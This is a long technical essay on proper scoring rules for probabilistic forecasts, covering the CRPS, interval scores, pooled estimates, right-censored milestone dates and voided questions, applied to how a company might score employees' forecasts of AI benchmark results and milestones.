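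Employees cannot redo a forecast from January 2025 without knowing what happened afterward. A company has to wait for new questions, and one new model may resolve several of them at once, much as one misjudged growth rate spoils 21 daily forecasts.

### Two forecasters and four benchmarks

The formula for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, makes it easy to try the CRPS on AI results. For a forecast with centre μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

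CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of z. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) gives the same formula with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

Two hypothetical forecasters predict AI results on two benchmarks at the end of 2025. Both centre their forecasts on the survey medians that Epoch AI reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The medians were 40% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 62% for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The narrow forecaster uses a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the wide forecaster uses 20. The actual results were 40.7% on FrontierMath and 82% on Cybench.

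| Benchmark | Centre | Result | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 | 2.36 | 4.68 |
| Cybench | 62 | 82 | 14.53 | 12.05 |
| Total of these two | | | 16.88 | 16.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | 4.27 | 5.67 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 72.6 | 7.95 | 7.74 |
| Total of all four | | | 29.10 | 30.14 |

After two questions, the wide forecaster is ahead by only 0.15 (the totals use unrounded scores). If the best Cybench result had been 81% instead of 82%, the narrow forecaster would have been ahead by 0.13. Adding two more benchmarks from the same survey, SWE-bench Verified for repairing software and OSWorld for using a computer, puts the narrow forecaster ahead by 1.04.

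Revising a recorded result can change which forecaster wins a question. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%. With the earlier figure, the narrow forecaster would have won that question with a score of 3.87 to the wide forecaster's 5.46, but with the revised figure the wide forecaster wins.

Suppose the wide forecaster believed the standard deviation was 10 but doubled it for safety. Under that belief, the expected score is 5.64 per question for an honest report and 6.56 for the doubled one, so hedging worsens it by 0.92. (Halving the spread would worsen it by only half as much, so the CRPS tends to favour narrow forecasts.) On Cybench, however, the wider forecast gained 2.48, so one surprise can offset the expected loss from hedging on two or three questions.

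The diagnostic from the COVID-19 study gives 1.52 for the narrow forecaster over the four benchmarks and 0.38 for the wide one, which suggests a best spread of about 12 points. But if the narrow forecaster's spread of 10 points were exactly right and the questions were independent, a value of 1.52 or more would occur 19% of the time.

### Choosing the units

The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so adding scores from different quantities gives a total that depends on the choice of units. The same survey asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Treated as a single-number forecast, the median scores 14.4 if revenue is measured in billions of dollars and 14,400 if it is measured in millions. Added to the benchmark scores, 14.4 would count about as much as the Cybench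 miss, while 14,400 would decide the ranking.

Percentage points are a sensible unit for benchmarks that run from 0 to 100%, since a ten-point error means a tenth of the tasks on any of them. Their drawback is that forecasts near the top of the scale can put probability on impossible results. For example, a normal forecast centred on 88% with a standard deviation of 20 points puts 27% of its probability above 100%. Moving that probability down to exactly 100% improves the score whatever happens, and Jordan and colleagues' software can score distributions limited in this way.

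Logarithms suit quantities that grow by multiplication. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends them for epidemics, and the same reasons apply equally well to revenue and to the length of tasks that AI can do. For example, Greenblatt projected that AI systems would complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. A point forecast of 16 hours misses by 16 hours if the truth is 32 hours, and by 8 if the truth is 8. Both errors are a factor of two, so on a logarithmic scale both score ln 2, or 0.69.

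A logarithmic score also measures how well someone forecast the growth rate. The revenue forecast misses by ln(30.4/16) = 0.64. If the forecast and result start from the same revenue a year earlier, this is exactly the error in the continuously compounded annual growth rate, whatever that starting revenue was. This is useful here because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was already several months out of date.

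To keep the score proper, the scorer has to take the logarithms of the forecast and the result before computing the CRPS. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS instead makes the score improper, and over-confident models then came out best in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues. Dividing the forecast and the result by the result can also make the score improper, because forecasters don't know the result in advance. If a quantity can be zero, the scorer has to add a small constant before taking logarithms. The choice of constant affects the scores, though Bosse and colleagues suggest that it makes little difference for values more than five times as large as the constant.

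The choice of scale can change how forecasters compare. Bosse and colleagues scored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations on both natural and logarithmic scales. The models' order for a single forecast was mostly the same on both scales. Their relative performance changed considerably when scores were averaged over many places and dates, although a combined forecast stayed on top. Large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the average on the natural scale, while the logarithmic scale penalised models more for missing the start of a wave. For AI, scoring revenue in dollars would make the largest companies and latest years count most, while using logarithms would give more weight to predicting the start of rapid growth, when revenue is still small. A company should choose the scale before anyone forecasts, because otherwise it could pick the one on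 which its preferred forecasters score well.

Another approach is to remove the units from the score. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) proposes a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on scale and applies it to 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. Each expert answered between 7 and 21 questions, about as many as an AI lab employee might see resolve in a few years. Removing the units doesn't make the questions equally hard, though. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, the question explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell in an expert's distribution, and the expert explained less than 2%. If employees answered different questions, the differences between their scores would therefore mostly reflect which questions they answered.

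### When people give a few percentiles

Few people can draw a whole distribution, but most can give a median and a range. An 80% interval runs from a lower end l, with a 10% chance of a result below it, to an upper end u, with a 10% chance of a result above it. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proposed the interval score for such forecasts. In the version where lower is better, it is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing:

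interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

Here α is the chance of a result outside the interval, 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each point by which the result misses the interval adds a penalty of 10. This multiplier makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the width and removes 10 points of penalty if the result is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher result exceeds 10%, so the forecaster does best by stopping where an honest 80% interval ends.

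On Cybench, the narrow forecaster's 80% interval runs from 49.2 to 74.8, a width of 25.6. The result of 82 is 7.2 points above the interval, and adding the penalty for that miss to the width gives a score of 97.5. The wide forecaster's interval extends to 87.6 and contains the result, so its score is just its width, 51.3.

The weighted interval score combines the median m with K intervals of different widths:

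WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ ] / (K + ½)

Bracher and colleagues show that this approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced intervals grows. They recommend it for COVID-19 forecasts with 11 intervals and a median, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* uses it to score people's predictions. With fewer intervals the approximation is rougher. These are the two forecasters' totals for FrontierMath and Cybench:

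| What each forecaster reports | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution (CRPS) | 16.88 | 16.73 |
| Median and 80% interval | 15.11 | 13.73 |
| Median, 50% and 80% intervals | 17.06 | 16.24 |

With only three numbers per question, the wide forecaster's lead grows from 0.15 to 1.37, because the 80% interval weights the Cybench miss heavily. With five numbers, the lead is 0.82. A lab that scores its staff should probably ask everyone for the same percentiles, including at least the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th.

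The weighted interval score also splits into a part for width, a part for results above the forecast and a part for results below it, so a forecaster can learn more from it than from a single total. Bracher and colleagues use this split to compare two flu models from the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but one model missed by more and scored 0.35 percentage points, worse than the other's 0.25. The other model scored better even though it was too cautious, with 80% intervals that contained every result.

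The score depends on a forecast's distance from the result as well as its width. In another of their examples, two forecasts of a count have means of 60 and 80, and the result is 190. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) give the scores in *Correction* as 105.3 and 88.9, respectively. The forecast with a mean of 80 was closer and scored better, even though it was narrower.

### Pooling a few estimates

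A company might instead ask several employees for one number each and treat the answers as a distribution. With m answers x₁ to xₘ, the usual formula averages the distance from each answer to the result, then subtracts half the average distance over all m² pairs of answers. These pairs include each answer paired with itself, at distance zero, so the formula understates the spread and reduces the credit for it by a fraction 1/m, which is half for two employees and a quarter for four.

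*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) calculates how much this matters. Suppose the results have a standard deviation of 1 and the panel's answers are random draws from a distribution with the same centre. The panel should score best when that distribution also has a standard deviation of 1. Under the ordinary CRPS, it scores best when the standard deviation is 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. A company that used the ordinary score to choose between small panels would therefore tend to pick ones whose members agree too closely.

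The correction is to leave out the self-comparisons, as *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) does:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − [1/(2m(m − 1))] ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

If three employees say 30, 40 and 60 and the result is 50, the ordinary score is 6.67, as before. The employees' average error is 13.33 and their answers lie 20 apart on average, so the fair score is 13.33 − 20/2 = 3.33. The correction can be much smaller. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro found that the correction lowered the scores by about 5% and left their order unchanged.

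The choice between the ordinary and fair scores depends on what the company wants to know. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation of the software library scoringrules, recommends the ordinary score when people will make decisions from the pooled answers as they stand. The fair score is for judging the wider distribution from which the answers came, for example to learn whether a larger panel recruited in the same way would forecast well.

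The fair score assumes that answers are independent, but colleagues' answers rarely are, because they use the same internal models and talk to each other. For yes-or-no forecasts, Ferro gives a correction that allows for correlation. For four panel members with a correlation of 0.5, it is five times as large as the correction for independent members. But the company would need to know the correlation beforehand, since estimating it from the same panel makes the score unfair again. For some kinds of dependence, no useful fair score exists.

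A more basic problem is that people asked for one number usually give their best guess, and the spread of those guesses doesn't measure their uncertainty. Suppose four employees all expect 62% on Cybench, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their pooled answers have no spread, so both the ordinary and the fair score equal the absolute error of 20. If the company had asked each employee for a distribution and averaged the distributions, the score would have been 12.05.

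## Scoring forecast dates when the milestone has not happened yet

An employee can forecast when AI will reach a milestone by giving a distribution over dates, which the company can score with the CRPS once the date is known. However, some milestones usually haven't been reached when the company scores the forecasts. If it asks for forecasts in January 2025 and scores them in December 2026, it knows the exact date of every milestone that AI systems have reached, but for the rest it knows only that the date is later than December 2026. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The standard example is a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

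Scoring the milestones that have happened and leaving the others for later makes even a proper scoring rule improper, and it favours people who predicted early dates. Suppose an employee thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, and the company will score the forecast after two years, but only if the milestone has arrived. The employee's best report then spreads all the probability evenly over the first two years. If the forecast is scored, that report has an expected CRPS of 0.33 years, while the honest one has 0.67. The honest report does worse because it puts 50% on the third and fourth years, and the forecast is never scored if the milestone arrives then.

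*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem with disasters. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. A company that reports separate average scores for milestones reached and milestones missed would therefore mislead its readers, even if it scored every question.

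### An experiment with 10,000 dates

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, measured the bias in a simulation. They generated 10,000 products, each of which fails after three stages of random length, averaging three, two and one months. Five imaginary forecasters give a distribution for each product's failure date. One knows only the overall distribution of failure dates. A second also knows how long the first stage lasted. The other three know how long the first two stages lasted and differ only in what they assume about the third. The ideal forecaster uses the correct distribution for the third stage, the early forecaster assumes its average length is half the true value, and the late forecaster assumes it is three times the true value.

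The table shows their average scores, where lower is better. A sound method should give the ideal forecaster the best score and the second forecaster a better score than the first.

| Forecaster | All dates known | Only failures by month 4 | Survival-CRPS, month 2 | CRPS cut off at month 6 | CRPS cut off at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows overall distribution | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.059 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
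| Knows first stage | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.025 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Ideal | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.007 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Early | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.005 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Late | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.025 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

By month 4, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those ranks the early forecaster (0.237) ahead of the ideal one (0.315). The difference is statistically significant over the 10,000 cases, and collecting more questions would make the wrong ranking more certain instead of correcting it.

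### A repair that failed

Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, needed a score for training models that predict when patients will die. They had the records of about 3 million patients, and only 2.6% of those records included a date of death. Their survival-CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS if the event has happened. If it has not happened by the evaluation date τ, the score is

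∫₀^τ F(s)² ds

where F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s. Avati and colleagues stated that this score is proper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it is not.

In an evaluation at year 2, the score at the year-3 threshold includes a penalty of (1 − F(3))² for any probability left beyond year 3 if the event has already happened, but excludes that threshold if it hasn't. Probability placed after the evaluation date can therefore worsen the score but never improve it, so the best report has F(τ) = 1, meaning certainty that the event will have happened by the evaluation date τ. The employee who thinks all dates in the next four years are equally likely can improve their expected score from 0.42 to 0.33 by moving the last 50% to just before the evaluation.

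Rindt and colleagues gave an example where the survival-CRPS, for which lower is better, is 3.884 for the true distribution and 1.646 for a false one. In the experiment with 10,000 products, it also gives the early forecaster a better score than the ideal one at month 2. Avati and colleagues had found that models trained on the survival-CRPS gave narrower predictions than models trained on the log score, which they counted as an advantage. The models stayed calibrated by their measure, but some of the narrowing may come from the flaw, since a model can improve its score by taking probability away from late dates.

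A company can make the same mistake with ordinary milestone questions, such as Clark's forecasts of automated AI research (30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028). If the milestone arrives in mid-2027, both questions resolve yes, and a company that scores every resolved question at the end of 2027 would count both forecasts. If it hasn't arrived by then, the company would count only the 30%. The 60% can count at that evaluation only if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who knew the procedure would raise it to 100%. Counting each question on its deadline, even if it resolved long before, fixes this.

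### Censoring the forecast too

The threshold-weighted CRPS does this for a full distribution. It adds up the Brier scores for all dates before τ and ignores later dates, whether or not the milestone has happened:

twCRPS(F, t) = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

Here t is the date of the milestone. If the milestone has not happened yet, 1{s ≥ t} is 0 at every date s up to τ. The score is proper because it counts the same dates in every case, and on evaluation day everyone knows whether the milestone had happened by each date.

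The log score has a similar version. With f as the forecast's probability density, it is

−ln f(t) if the milestone happened before τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it did not.

Both formulas follow from a theorem that Taggart and colleagues state for a fixed evaluation date. Under this theorem, the scorer censors the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then applies any strictly proper scoring rule. Every date after τ counts as "not by τ", so the scorer adds up the probability that the forecaster gave to those dates and treats the total as the probability of "not by τ".

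The proof is that if F describes what a forecaster believes about the date, then the lumped version of F describes what they believe the company will know on evaluation day, and a proper rule gives them the best expected score for reporting that belief. For the log score, Rindt and colleagues split the expected loss from a wrong report into two nonnegative parts. One comes from a wrong probability that the event happens by τ, and the other from wrong timing within the period before τ.

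de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, prove a more general theorem, for any range of outcomes that an evaluator cares about. They also compare censoring with conditioning, which rescales the forecast so that all of its probability falls inside the range. Conditioning loses information about how likely the range was. For example, let forecaster A spread their probability evenly over the next four years and forecaster B over the next eight. Given that the milestone arrives within two years, both forecasts become "equally likely at any time in those two years". A score based on conditioning can't tell them apart, although A gave the first two years a 50% chance and B gave them 25%.

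In the experiment, the threshold-weighted CRPS and its log version both rank the ideal forecaster first, whether the cut-off is 6 or 12 months. Taggart and colleagues also used the score to compare two systems' real forecasts of when an Australian river would flood, at eight places and 665 forecast times. At over 81% of those times, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days that the forecasts covered. The systems' scores, 3.29 and 3.74 hours, still differed significantly (p = 0.03). When only the middle 50% range of each forecast was scored, the difference was no longer significant. The method can therefore distinguish forecasters even when most events have not happened, but this test used hundreds of forecasts, and a lab employee may have only ten.

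### Two forecasters after two years

Suppose a company evaluates A and B after two years. If the milestone has not happened, the right answer for every date so far was 0. A's probability that it would happen by each date s was s/4, so A scores ∫₀² (s/4)² ds = 8/48, or 0.167. B's probability was s/8, so B scores 0.042. If the milestone happened at the end of year 1, A scores 1/48 for the dates before it and 19/48 for the dates after it, a total of 0.417.

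| By the end of year 2 | CRPS, A | CRPS, B | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Milestone came at year 1 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 1.39 | 2.08 |

B scores better than A if the milestone is late, and worse if it is early. If A's beliefs are exactly right, A's expected CRPS is lower (0.333 versus 0.375), as it should be under a proper score. But B still scores better 57% of the time. This happens if the milestone has not happened by the evaluation, which has a 50% chance, or if it happens in the last three months or so before the evaluation, because "not yet" was the right answer for most of the two years.

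### What the score cannot judge

A score that stops at year 2 doesn't measure the forecaster's beliefs about later years. Suppose a third forecaster, C, agrees with A about the first two years but spreads the remaining 50% over the next century. A and C will get identical scores whatever happens. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, make the same point about medicine, where a study that follows patients for two years cannot test a five-year probability without extrapolating. Someone with a good score at the end of 2026 has shown some skill at forecasting up to then, but the score isn't evidence about whether their forecast for 2030 is equally good.

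*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* proposes scoring forecasts immediately by comparing them with a suitable stand-in for the outcome. For distant AI milestones, the most obvious stand-in is the average forecast of some other group. That would work badly for lab staff, because employees would lose points for using inside information.

The ordinary CRPS can't handle forecasts that include "never", but the version with a cut-off can, because it counts "never" as "not by τ". A forecaster who puts 30% on "never" and spreads the other 70% evenly over four years gives the first two years a 35% chance. If the milestone hasn't happened by the end of those two years, they score 0.082 on the CRPS and 0.43 on the log score. They would have scored the same if they had put the 30% on the year 2100 instead.

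Taggart and colleagues prove that a company can score medians, other percentiles and ranges between percentiles at the cut-off τ by treating any forecast date later than τ as τ. It can't score averages. Two employees may give the same probability for every date up to τ and still give different average dates, because one expects a longer delay if the milestone hasn't happened by then. At τ, the company can't tell which average is better.

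Even a median that can be scored may be uninformative. A's median is year 2 and B's is year 4, so at an evaluation after two years both count as 2 and the forecasters tie whatever happens. In the experiment with 10,000 products, Taggart and colleagues compared the 90th percentiles of the two less informed forecasters at month 6. In about 97% of cases, both percentiles were later than month 6, and the comparison could not reliably separate the forecasters with 10,000 cases but could with 500,000. A company that wants to score its staff within a year or two should therefore ask for early percentiles, such as the 10th, or for the probability that each milestone happens by several near dates.

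### The evaluation date can change the ranking

Suppose the milestone arrives at the end of year 3. The table shows the threshold-weighted CRPS for A and B at different evaluation dates.

| Evaluated after | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.167 | 0.042 | B |
| 3 years | 0.563 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 years | 0.583 | 0.458 | B |
| 5 years | 0.583 | 0.651 | A |
| 8 years | 0.583 | 0.792 | A |

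The lead changes between years 4 and 5, although nothing happened in that time. A was certain that the milestone would arrive by year 4, so A's score stops rising there. B gave a large probability to later dates, and each adds a penalty as the cut-off passes it. Under the log score, B leads until the milestone arrives, and A then leads permanently by 1.39 to 2.08, because the log score depends only on the density at the date of the event.

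Such reversals can also happen for reasons other than luck. In the experiment, the late forecaster beats the one who knows only the first stage at 6 months (0.380 against 0.440) but loses at 12 months (0.943 against 0.920). Looking at each date separately, Taggart and colleagues found that the late forecaster gives better probabilities for dates up to about six and a half months, and the other forecaster for dates after seven. Neither ranking is wrong, and someone deciding what to do in the next six months should prefer the late forecaster despite the bias. The ideal forecaster leads at every date, so with a long enough record, only imperfect forecasters can change places in this way.

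The company has to fix the evaluation date before anyone forecasts, because otherwise it could wait until its preferred forecaster is ahead. It also shouldn't evaluate forecasts on the day the milestone arrives, even though that is when people are most likely to ask who predicted it. The right answer for every earlier date was "not yet", so someone who forecast "never" would get a perfect CRPS of zero. The company could simply announce a series of dates, such as the last day of each year until 2030, and publish the scores for all of them.

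Forecasts made at different times can share an evaluation date. If that date is the end of 2026, a forecast from January 2025 has a cut-off of 24 months and one from July 2026 has a cut-off of 6 months, and both employees can know their cut-off when they forecast. But the CRPS adds up penalties over time, so the older forecast will usually count for more in a total. Dividing each score by the length of its period would give the forecasts more equal weight, and the score would remain proper because the forecaster can't influence the length.

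### When nobody knows how long observation will last

Sometimes nobody can fix the cut-off beforehand. The maintainers of a benchmark may stop testing new models at any time, for example. If they stop after the milestone has been reached, the company may never learn how long they would otherwise have continued. Jonkers and colleagues handle this by averaging the score over all the cut-offs that are still possible, given what the company knows. For the CRPS this gives

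∫₀^y F(s)² ds + d ∫_y^∞ [G(s)/G(y)] (1 − F(s))² ds

Here y is the date of the milestone or of the end of observation, whichever came first, and d is 1 if the milestone came first and 0 if it didn't. G(s) is the probability that observation would continue beyond s.

Suppose the maintainers were equally likely to stop after two years or after four, and the milestone arrived at year 1. A would score 0.417 with the first cut-off and 0.583 with the second, and B would score 0.667 and 1.458. Each forecaster's score is the average of the two, which is 0.50 for A and 1.06 for B. The log score doesn't require averaging, because if the milestone has happened, the score is −ln f(y) whatever the cut-off would have been, and if testing ended before the milestone happened, the company knows the cut-off. This makes the log score more convenient for a company that has no idea how long its tests will last.

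The weights must come from the way observation ends (the censoring process), not from the forecast being scored, because forecasters who supply the weights can use them to hide their own errors. Jonkers and colleagues tested both approaches in simulations with four kinds of censoring. Their own scores, with weights from the censoring process, ranked the true distribution first every time. An older log score that takes its weights from each forecast ranked it second in three of the four. In the simulation designed as a stress test, a similar Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.025 for the true distribution and 0.018 for a forecast with nearly all its probability on the latest possible dates.

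### Voided questions

Companies also withdraw tests and whole categories of capability, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks. Forecasting tournaments often void questions that depend on a withdrawn test or category, so nobody gets a score for them. Voiding can bring back the bias towards early dates, because a question that has already resolved yes can no longer be voided.

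A's forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone happens within two years, including a 25% chance that it happens in the first year. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the company withdraws the test after one year, for reasons unrelated to the milestone. If the milestone happens in the first year, the question always counts. Otherwise, the question has a 50% chance of being void. By A's own beliefs, the question therefore has a 37.5% chance of counting and resolving yes, and a 25% chance of counting and resolving no. Among the questions that count, 60% resolve yes, so A's best report is 60% instead of 50%.

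A company can correct this in two ways. If it has only one probability from each person, it can use the weighted Brier score that Jonkers and colleagues derive. A yes in the first year then gets half weight, because half of the questions still open then become void. The weighted chances of a yes and a no are both 25%, so A's best report is 50% again. If the company has full distributions, it can score every forecast on that test up to the day of the withdrawal. With the CRPS, it has to use the same cut-off for questions on that test that had already resolved yes. Otherwise dates after the withdrawal would count only when the milestone had happened, which is the flaw in the survival-CRPS.

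Both corrections assume that a test's withdrawal is unrelated to how close the milestone was, which is doubtful for AI tests. If a company drops a test because its models are about to pass it, the voided questions are mostly ones that would soon have resolved yes. Scoring them as "not yet" makes people who forecast early dates look worse than they were. If a company drops a test because no model is making progress on it, the error favours those people instead. Jonkers and colleagues had the same problem with intensive-care patients. Their records gave the time of every discharge or death, but unmeasured factors such as severity of illness could affect both when a patient left and when the patient's kidneys would have failed. They warn that no score can generally remove this distortion using the observed data alone.

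It is better to keep the test going. A milestone question could include a clause like this:

> If the company withdraws the test, an outside evaluator will run the last published version until the deadline. If that is impossible, the scorer will count every forecast on this test up to the day of withdrawal, including forecasts on questions that have already resolved.

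## Which wrong forecasts each scoring rule treats more kindly

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the true probabilities. No employee's forecast will match them exactly, so a company that compares its staff is comparing wrong forecasts. Being proper doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts a rule scores better, and the common rules often rank them differently.

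### Too narrow or too wide

Suppose a benchmark result follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Three forecasters get the centre right but state different spreads. The table shows their expected scores, where lower is better. The log scores leave out a constant that is the same for all three.

| Stated spread | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 1.307 |
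| 1 (true) | 0.564 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.818 |

The forecaster who states the true spread scores best under both rules, but the overconfident forecaster comes second under the CRPS and the over-wide one comes second under the log score. Under the CRPS, halving the true spread scores as badly as stating 1.66 times the true spread. Under the log score, it scores as badly as stating 3.55 times the true spread.

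Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the CRPS result holds for distributions of any shape. If G is the true distribution, forecasting F instead of G raises the expected CRPS by ∫(F − G)² dx. Swapping F and G doesn't change this penalty, so stating a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 incurs the same penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. The second error is equivalent to stating 0.5 when the truth is 1, but on twice the scale, which doubles the penalty. Doubling the spread therefore incurs exactly twice the penalty of halving it, and overstating it by a factor of k incurs k times the penalty of understating it by k.

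The log score doesn't depend on the units, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and which error scores better depends on the shape of the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that overstating the scale scores better than understating it by the same factor for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, and that the opposite is true for the inverse gamma. For Poisson counts, understating the rate scores better than overstating it by the same factor. If AI systems pass an average of four milestones a year, forecasting an average of two worsens the expected log score by 0.77, and forecasting eight worsens it by 1.23.

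Under the CRPS, a forecast centred ten points too high has the same expected score as one centred ten points too low. The same is true of the log score if the true distribution is symmetric.

These results depend on what counts as an equal error. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2011) concluded that the CRPS penalizes opposite errors equally, but by opposite errors he meant forecasts whose cumulative probabilities differ from the truth by the same amounts in opposite directions. Halving and doubling the spread are not opposites in that sense, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

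### Too early or too late

For milestone dates, the same asymmetry can favour early or late forecasts. Suppose the wait for a milestone follows an exponential distribution with an average of four years, so the chance of it arriving in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. Two forecasters also use exponential distributions, but one assumes an average of two years and the other assumes eight. The table shows how much each error adds to the expected score.

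| Score | Average of 2 years (too early) | Average of 8 years (too late) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, date known | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| CRPS, cut off at 2 years | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Log score, date known | 0.307 | 0.193 |
| Log score, cut off at 2 years | 0.121 | 0.076 |

If the company waits until it knows the date, the CRPS penalises the late forecaster twice as much as the early one. If it evaluates after two years, the CRPS penalises the early forecaster more than twice as much as the late one, and it continues to favour the late forecaster until the cut-off reaches about 6.7 years. Under the log score, the late forecaster does better at every cut-off, because a cut-off multiplies both penalties by the same factor, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. A company that scores its staff within a few years can therefore expect either rule to favour late forecasts.

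Once the date is known, computing the CRPS on the logarithms of the waiting times gives the same penalty to a forecast that is too short by a factor of two as to one that is too long by a factor of two, because both errors shift the forecast's centre by the same distance on the log scale. But it then penalizes errors of the same number of years differently depending on their direction. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting of the CRPS can treat both kinds of error evenly.

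### Rankings that change with the rule

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these effects in weekly forecasts of Covid-19 deaths by US state, which dozens of teams sent to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub between April 2020 and March 2023. They ranked ten leading forecasters under both rules. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS than under the log score, and again none ranked lower. Oliver Wyman's model ranked fourth under the log score and eighth under the CRPS, while Steve McConnell's ranked sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS. The hub's combined forecast ranked first under both.

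Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern among the top teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, which involved forecasting retail sales. In both cases the teams had submitted percentiles, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution before computing a log score, and their choices may have affected the rankings. The rankings also don't show whether the wide forecasts were too wide.

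Their test with 30 climate models is cleaner because it changes only the spread. They corrected the centre of each model's forecasts of summer temperature extremes and then reversed the error in the spread, so that a forecast 1.5 times too wide became 1.5 times too narrow. For all 30 models, the average CRPS improved when too-wide forecasts were made too narrow, and the average log score improved when too-narrow forecasts were made too wide.

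### When the pace of progress changes

Buchweitz and colleagues also argue that forecasters can hedge a proper score when conditions change after the forecasters have learned from past data. In their set-up, a forecaster knows exactly how widely past results varied, but the spread may since have changed, and is as likely to have grown by any given factor as to have shrunk by it. They ask whether the forecaster should still report the old spread.

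Suppose the old spread was 1 and the new one is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Under the log score, the best normal forecast has a spread of √((0.25 + 4)/2), or 1.46, which improves the expected score from 1.06 to 0.88. Under the CRPS, the best spread is 1.15, which improves the expected score only from 0.774 to 0.772. Widening helps because the worst scores come when the spread has doubled. Narrowing helps in some other cases, such as an exponential distribution scored with the quadratic rule, a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities.

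Someone who widens a forecast because conditions may have changed is being honestly uncertain, so calling this hedging is misleading. A forecaster who thinks the spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 believes in an even mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. Reporting that mixture gives an expected CRPS of 0.764, better than any single bell curve. Buchweitz and colleagues accept that the mixture scores best. Their result concerns forecasters who don't know the right mixture or can report only one type of curve.

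The set-up fits AI only partly, because a change of pace mostly moves the centre of the distribution. If revenue grows twice as fast as before, a forecast based on the old rate is too low, however accurate its spread. Widening the forecast still helps when its centre is wrong. If the true centre is equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below the forecast, the best normal forecast has a spread of 1.41 standard deviations under the log score and 1.47 under the CRPS. But an employee who thinks acceleration is more likely than a slowdown should also raise the forecast, which the symmetric set-up leaves out.

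The gains are also averages over many possible changes in the pace of progress, but the same change will affect all of an employee's forecasts for 2027. If progress stays steady, colleagues who ignored the risk of a change will probably score better on most of their questions.

### Exaggerating and hedging on yes-or-no questions

If the right probability is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but the 50% forecast has the better expected log score (0.693 against 0.765). Machete proves that whenever an event is more likely than not and two forecasts miss its probability by the same number of points in opposite directions, the more cautious one has the better expected log score. Under the spherical score, another proper rule, the more confident one does better.

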